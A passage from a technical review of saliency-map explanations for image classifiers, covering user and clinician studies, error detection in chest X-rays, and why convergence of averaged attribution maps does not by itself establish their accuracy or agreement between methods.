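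Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues describes maps that lack the information a user needs. In this experiment, the map and the curve together contained nearly all of that information, but many people failed to use it.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct maps. Baer and colleagues found that these ratings were related to accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the displaced maps were useless or misleading. Its classifier was also much simpler than a trained network.

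Other studies also use the name "forward simulation", but for an easier task. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw only the part of a photograph that a map had selected and guessed what the object was. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with the paper's own method and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores regions. This measures whether people can recognise the object in the selected region, so a map that outlined the object without using the network would also do well. Although participants guessed most accurately with Grad-CAM, they chose it as the best explanation in only 15.2% of trials, compared with 60.1% for the paper's method.

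### From single maps to the whole model

Several sensible maps do not establish that a model ignores spurious features. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that many inputs do not contain the spurious feature, so their maps cannot show whether the model uses it. If a watermark appears in 1% of the images, an auditor who inspects maps of 100 random images has a 37% chance of seeing no image with a watermark. The auditor would have to inspect 299 maps to reduce that chance below 5%.

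The study describes SpRAy, a method that groups large numbers of LRP maps by similarity so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map. This makes rare patterns easier to find. A person still needs a separate test to tell whether a pattern affects the prediction, because watermarks can score highly even in networks that never learned to use them as clues.

### Maps as a warning of errors

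Hospitals might hope to use maps to catch wrong predictions, assuming that a prediction is probably wrong if its map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, and checked 303,768 decisions per model at that hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam.

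Each map was scored by the share of its attribution on the lungs and heart, divided by that region's share of the image. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, measured how well this score separated correct alarms from false ones. At the original hospital, the AUROC was 0.484 for the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps and 0.646 for its confidence (the distance of the class score from the decision threshold). In Vietnam, it was 0.618 for the maps and 0.685 for confidence.

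Adding the maps to an error detector based on the model's confidence did not help. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site, and in Vietnam the maps made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023. Once confidence was taken into account, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Vietnam. A rule learned at the original hospital therefore adjusted the predicted risk of error in the wrong direction in Vietnam.

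The same Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. After Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, the maps' average rank correlation with the originals was 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer. A map can therefore depend on what a network has learned without being good at detecting the network's mistakes. In networks like this convolutional one, the class score is the class activation map's average plus a constant, so the map is not independent evidence about the prediction.

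The ratio is a coarse measure, however. Nearly all of the convolutional network's maps were concentrated on the chest, whether or not the finding was correct. A radiologist could look more closely and notice that a highlighted spot is healthy tissue. The study is strong evidence against using the ratio as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from the maps.

### Maps in the hands of experts

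Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a benefit. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both.

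The prediction therefore accounts for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The increase after the map appeared was not statistically significant, and because the steps always came in the same order, it could also have come from looking at the scan again. In another study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

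*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* has a similar problem. Participants saw the plain image, then a heatmap, then the model's diagnosis. When the model was right, they did significantly better at the final step than with the plain image. Because the final step included the diagnosis, this comparison does not show what the heatmap contributed.

Maps may also make doctors more willing to accept a model's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues found that 24 of 33 studies reported greater trust with explanations. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, which used SHAP and a rule-based method, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made its prediction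 wrong. The two studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to discourage uncritical agreement. The evidence is limited, since only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias and the median study had ten clinicians.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides the best evidence in favour of maps. In two preregistered experiments on real visual inspection tasks, domain experts made better decisions with heatmaps than with a model's predictions alone. This does not contradict the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, because an expert can look at the area a heatmap highlights and judge directly whether there is a defect, without inferring how the model would respond to a different image. A control group given equally precise markings from another source would show whether the benefit depends on the map faithfully explaining the model.

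## The argument from convergence to trust

The evidence so far on faithfulness, model sensitivity and usefulness came from experiments on the maps, not from convergence guarantees. One could still try to argue directly from convergence to trust:

1. The averaged map converges.
2. A converged map is repeatable.
3. Repeatability is part of reliability.
4. The limit is the quantity the user wants.
5. So users can trust the map.

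This is a reconstruction. Binder and colleagues do not make the argument.

The argument works for ordinary measurements but not for averaged maps. If a kitchen scale gives a slightly different reading each time, the mean of many readings approaches the true weight, provided that the errors cancel. With averaged maps, the variation comes from inputs that the user altered on purpose, and there is no known true score around which errors could cancel.

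### Convergence, repeatability and reliability

Premise 1 holds for independent samples if the scores have a finite mean, as the gradients of a ReLU network do. It may fail for rules that can divide by a number near zero.

Premise 2 holds for the scores, as long as the model, the method and the noise stay the same, but the ranking of pixels can still change between runs. Suppose two pixels have expected scores of 0.30 and 0.31, and their averaged scores vary independently, each with a standard error of 0.02. About 36% of runs put the pixels in the wrong order. With 100 times as many samples, only about 0.02% do. If the expected scores are equal, no number of samples makes the order repeatable.

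Premise 3 is true, but repeatability is only a part of reliability. In measurement theory, reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured. Let τ² be the variance of a pixel's expected score from image to image, and s² the variance of its score among the samples for one image. The reliability of an average of m samples is then

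λ = τ² / (τ² + s²/m)

Reliability approaches 1 as m grows, but only if τ² is above zero. A map that always marks the centre, whatever the network or image, converges after one sample, and changing the noise, the input or the training seed doesn't affect it. It may even look sensible, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. But τ² and s² are both zero, so its reliability is undefined, and the map explains nothing about any prediction.

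This map satisfies the first two premises perfectly, so those premises can't be what makes a map informative. Nobody would use such a map, and real methods do compute their scores from the network, but the example matters only for the logic of the argument.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the stability of a model's maps under colour changes can show whether the model relies on structure or on incidental colour. That conclusion would depend on how much the individual maps differ. The convergence of their average does not show this, because the average converges whether they differ a little or a lot. The maps would also have to reflect the model, since the centre map is stable under every colour change.

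### Whether the limit is what the user wants

Let θ be the score that the user wants for one pixel, and μ the expected score. The error of an average is the sum of two parts, (average − μ) and (μ − θ). If we square this sum and take the mean over many repeated runs, the cross term vanishes, because the sampling error has a mean of zero. This leaves

mean squared error = (μ − θ)² + s²/m

The difference μ − θ is the bias. With a bias of 0.3 and a per-sample variance of 1, the mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 at m = 25 and 0.10 at m = 100, and it never falls below 0.09. From m = 12 on, the squared bias is larger than the variance of the average.

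The table compares this method, A, with a method B that has no bias but four times A's variance, and with a centre map whose bias is 1.

| Method | m = 1 | m = 25 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bias 0.3, variance 1 | 1.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| B: bias 0, variance 4 | 4.00 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Centre map: bias 1, variance 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

B is the most accurate of the three once m exceeds 33, although it converges most slowly. Someone who chose the method whose averages converged fastest would choose the centre map instead.

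A convergence check cannot reveal the bias. The expected squared distance between two independent averages is 2s²/m, which does not depend on θ. The weight-independent bounds for LRP don't involve θ either.

The bias also depends on the question. In the suppressor example, the gradient gives x₂ a score of −1. This score is unbiased as a measure of how the output responds to x₂, but it has a bias of −1 as a measure of whether x₂ predicts the target by itself.

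Premise 4 is sometimes true. For example, a system may base its decisions on class scores averaged over noisy copies of the input, and the user may want SmoothGrad to give the slope of that average. A small sampling error then makes the map accurate for that purpose.

In other cases, premise 4 needs support from knowledge about the model. For behaviour near an input, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a general guarantee for complete and linear methods, even if the maps are exact. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative under weak or no assumptions about the model, but become informative if we can assume that the model is robust or simple. Convergence implies neither robustness nor simplicity, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

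### Converged maps that disagree

If every method converged to the map the user wants, they would all converge to the same map. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on two tabular datasets, news texts and photographs. On the tabular data, they increased the number of samples until the maps no longer changed significantly, and settled on 1,500 for SmoothGrad and 3,000 for LIME. On COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, they used all 128 subsets of features, which gave exact Shapley values.

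The methods still disagreed. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for more than one defendant. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and gradient times input use no random samples, so sampling error cannot explain why they differ.

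Disagreement varied widely. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

A convergence guarantee can establish that a disagreement between two methods is real. If two averaged maps are each within ε of their expected maps and lie a distance D apart, the expected maps are at least D − 2ε apart. When D is much larger than ε, more samples will not make the two methods agree.

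Krishna and colleagues suggest that the methods disagree because they may explain complex models wrongly in different ways. That can't be the whole reason, since the same pairs of methods also disagreed on logistic regression, whose class score is a weighted sum. The gradient and gradient times input are both exact for a weighted sum but rank its features differently, as they did for the two investments.

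*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a better explanation. It shows that eight methods, including all six in the comparison, fit a linear function to the model and differ only in which inputs they use and how they measure the error. For example, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline uses scaled-down copies, and KernelSHAP uses copies with some features switched off. Each map can therefore be correct for its own choice of inputs and error measure, even when the maps differ.

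They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Unless the model is itself linear, any linear explanation fits it badly in some neighbourhood, however well it fits in another. For example, every straight line differs from x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between −1 and 1. The user may not care about the neighbourhood where the fit is bad, so the theorem is a reason to name the neighbourhood an explanation is meant for, not to reject every explanation.

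Their experiments fit this account. On a model that predicts life expectancy, they changed the features that each map ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set those features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

Different baselines are another source of disagreement, and the main one according to Koenen and Wright (2024) in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. A feature with weight 1, value 2 and an average of 2 contributes 2 relative to a baseline of zero, but nothing relative to its average. Their simulations correlated each feature's scores over 1,000 test cases with its true effects. On standardised data, most methods that measure contributions matched the true effects closely.

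This result is weaker than it looks. In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, and correlation is unaffected by such shifts, so the measure removes this source of disagreement by design. The simulated data also had no interactions or correlated features. Baselines also can't explain why the gradient, which uses no baseline, disagrees with the other methods.

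Han and colleagues and Koenen and Wright also disagree about what a correct map is. For a weighted sum of features, Han and colleagues want a map to return the weights wᵢ, and they recommend SmoothGrad, among other methods, for continuous data. Koenen and Wright want scores proportional to the contributions wᵢxᵢ and consider SmoothGrad unsuitable for this purpose, although they found it very good at separating features that matter from those that don't. SmoothGrad converges after one sample on such a model, and its limit has no bias by Han and colleagues' standard but can have a large bias by Koenen and Wright's.

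Even a single method's averaged maps can converge to contradictory results under different settings. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained a network to detect floods in satellite radar images. They replaced patches of each image and recorded how much the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere. When the replacements were random, they averaged the maps from several draws. The maps still depended on the size and shape of the patches and on what replaced them, and sometimes contradicted each other.

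One replacement was the lowest pixel value, which usually looks like water in radar images, so using it on dry land is like flooding the land. Another was the average background, which is like draining the water when it replaces a lake. Both replacements are fixed values, so the resulting maps have no sampling error to remove.

Agreement between methods would not prove premise 4 either. The five methods that Clark and colleagues tested gave similar results, and all scored a bright watermark highly whether or not it was informative. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, which gave the watermark low pixel values, most methods scored it lower. The methods thus seem to agree partly because they all respond to the size of the pixel values. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to control, during training,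 how much explanation methods disagree about a model.

Few practitioners seem to choose between methods by the question each one answers. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 participants had seen methods disagree in their work. Seven followed personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm; five had no way to resolve the conflict; and two proposed a measure such as fidelity.

### What convergence does support

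Convergence rules out approximation error as the explanation for a surprising map or a disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and their treatment of absent features, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget, where convergence results are useful. One should report a substantive disagreement only if none of these checks accounts for the difference.

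They also help users choose m. For method A in the table, going from 100 to 1,000 samples takes ten times the computation and lowers the error only from 0.10 to 0.091. The extra computation would be more useful for testing a second noise level or another method. In practice users don't know the bias, so they can only check that s²/m is small compared with the differences that matter for the task.

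Comparisons between methods also need converged maps. Method A can look better than method B at 25 samples and worse at 100. A benchmark at 25 samples is fair for someone who can run only 25, but it doesn't show which method has the better converged map. That requires raising the number of samples, m, until the ranking stops changing.

Finally, low reliability limits how useful a map can be. Suppose a hospital reduces each map to one number, such as the average score inside the lungs, and hopes that this number M predicts some outcome C, such as a wrong diagnosis. M is the sum of its limit T for that image and a sampling error that is unrelated to both T and C. The covariance of M and C is therefore the covariance of T and C, which is at most sd(T) · sd(C). Dividing by sd(M) · sd(C) gives

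|corr(M, C)| ≤ sd(T) / sd(M) = √λ

If T has a variance of 0.04 between images and single samples have a variance of 1, the reliability at m = 25 is 0.5, so no outcome can correlate with M above 0.71. This limit rises to 0.89 at m = 100 and 0.97 at m = 400. A hospital that found no correlation at m = 25 might reasonably try more samples.

But a perfectly reliable number can still have no correlation with the outcome, because the cap is only an upper limit. In their study of heart videos, Han and Kim trained the transformer three times with different seeds and each time measured how well the map's overlap with the ventricle identified the cases in which the model depended on the ventricle. The AUROC was 0.515, 0.508 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance. They count this stability in the measure's favour. But random scores would also give values near 0.5 every time, so the result may be stable because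 overlap contains almost no information about what this model uses.

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain why the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad is so close to zero (0.001). For photographs, Krishna and colleagues used 200 SmoothGrad samples, well above the usual 50, but did not choose that number by a convergence check. The reliability formula applies only roughly to rank correlations, but it gives a sense of how much sampling error could matter. If sampling error made up 99% of the variance in the SmoothGrad maps, it would multiply the correlation by √0.01 = 0.1, so the converged maps would still have a correlation of only about 0.01.

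### When an average is more accurate than its members

There is one sense in which averaging is guaranteed to help. Let A₁, …, Aₘ be maps with average Ā, and let θ be a fixed target map. Then

(1/m) · Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − θ‖² = ‖Ā − θ‖² + (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Ā‖²

The last term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the averaged map is never larger than the average squared error of the individual maps. For example, if two maps give a pixel the scores 1 and 5 and the target is 2, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average score is 3, which has a squared error of 1. The result follows from the convexity of the square, so it holds even if the samples are dependent or m is small.

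It also holds for infidelity, for a fixed input and a fixed distribution of changes to it, because infidelity is the average of the squares of errors that are linear in the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a related result in which smoothing a map lowers its sensitivity to small input changes and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity.

Measures based on rankings have no such guarantee. Suppose the output is max(x₁, x₂), so x₃ has no effect. If two maps give the scores (5, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 4), both rank a relevant feature first. Their average, (2.5, 2.5, 4), ranks x₃ first, so it has a worse insertion curve than either map.

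Even for squared error, the guarantee compares the average with its members, not with the map of the original input. For example, f(x) = |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.1. If we add noise with σ = 1, about 54% of the noisy copies have slope 1 and 46% have slope −1, so their mean squared error is 1.84. The average of these slopes converges to 0.08, which has a squared error of 0.85, while the plain gradient has no error.

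The guarantee also fails if the quantity being estimated changes from sample to sample. If the user wants the slope at each noisy copy, the single maps have no error, while the converged average of 0.08 has a mean squared error of 0.99. This can happen with test-time augmentation. A pathologist who wants to know why a model's output differed between two recoloured versions of a slide needs a separate map for each version, because averaging the maps would remove the difference.
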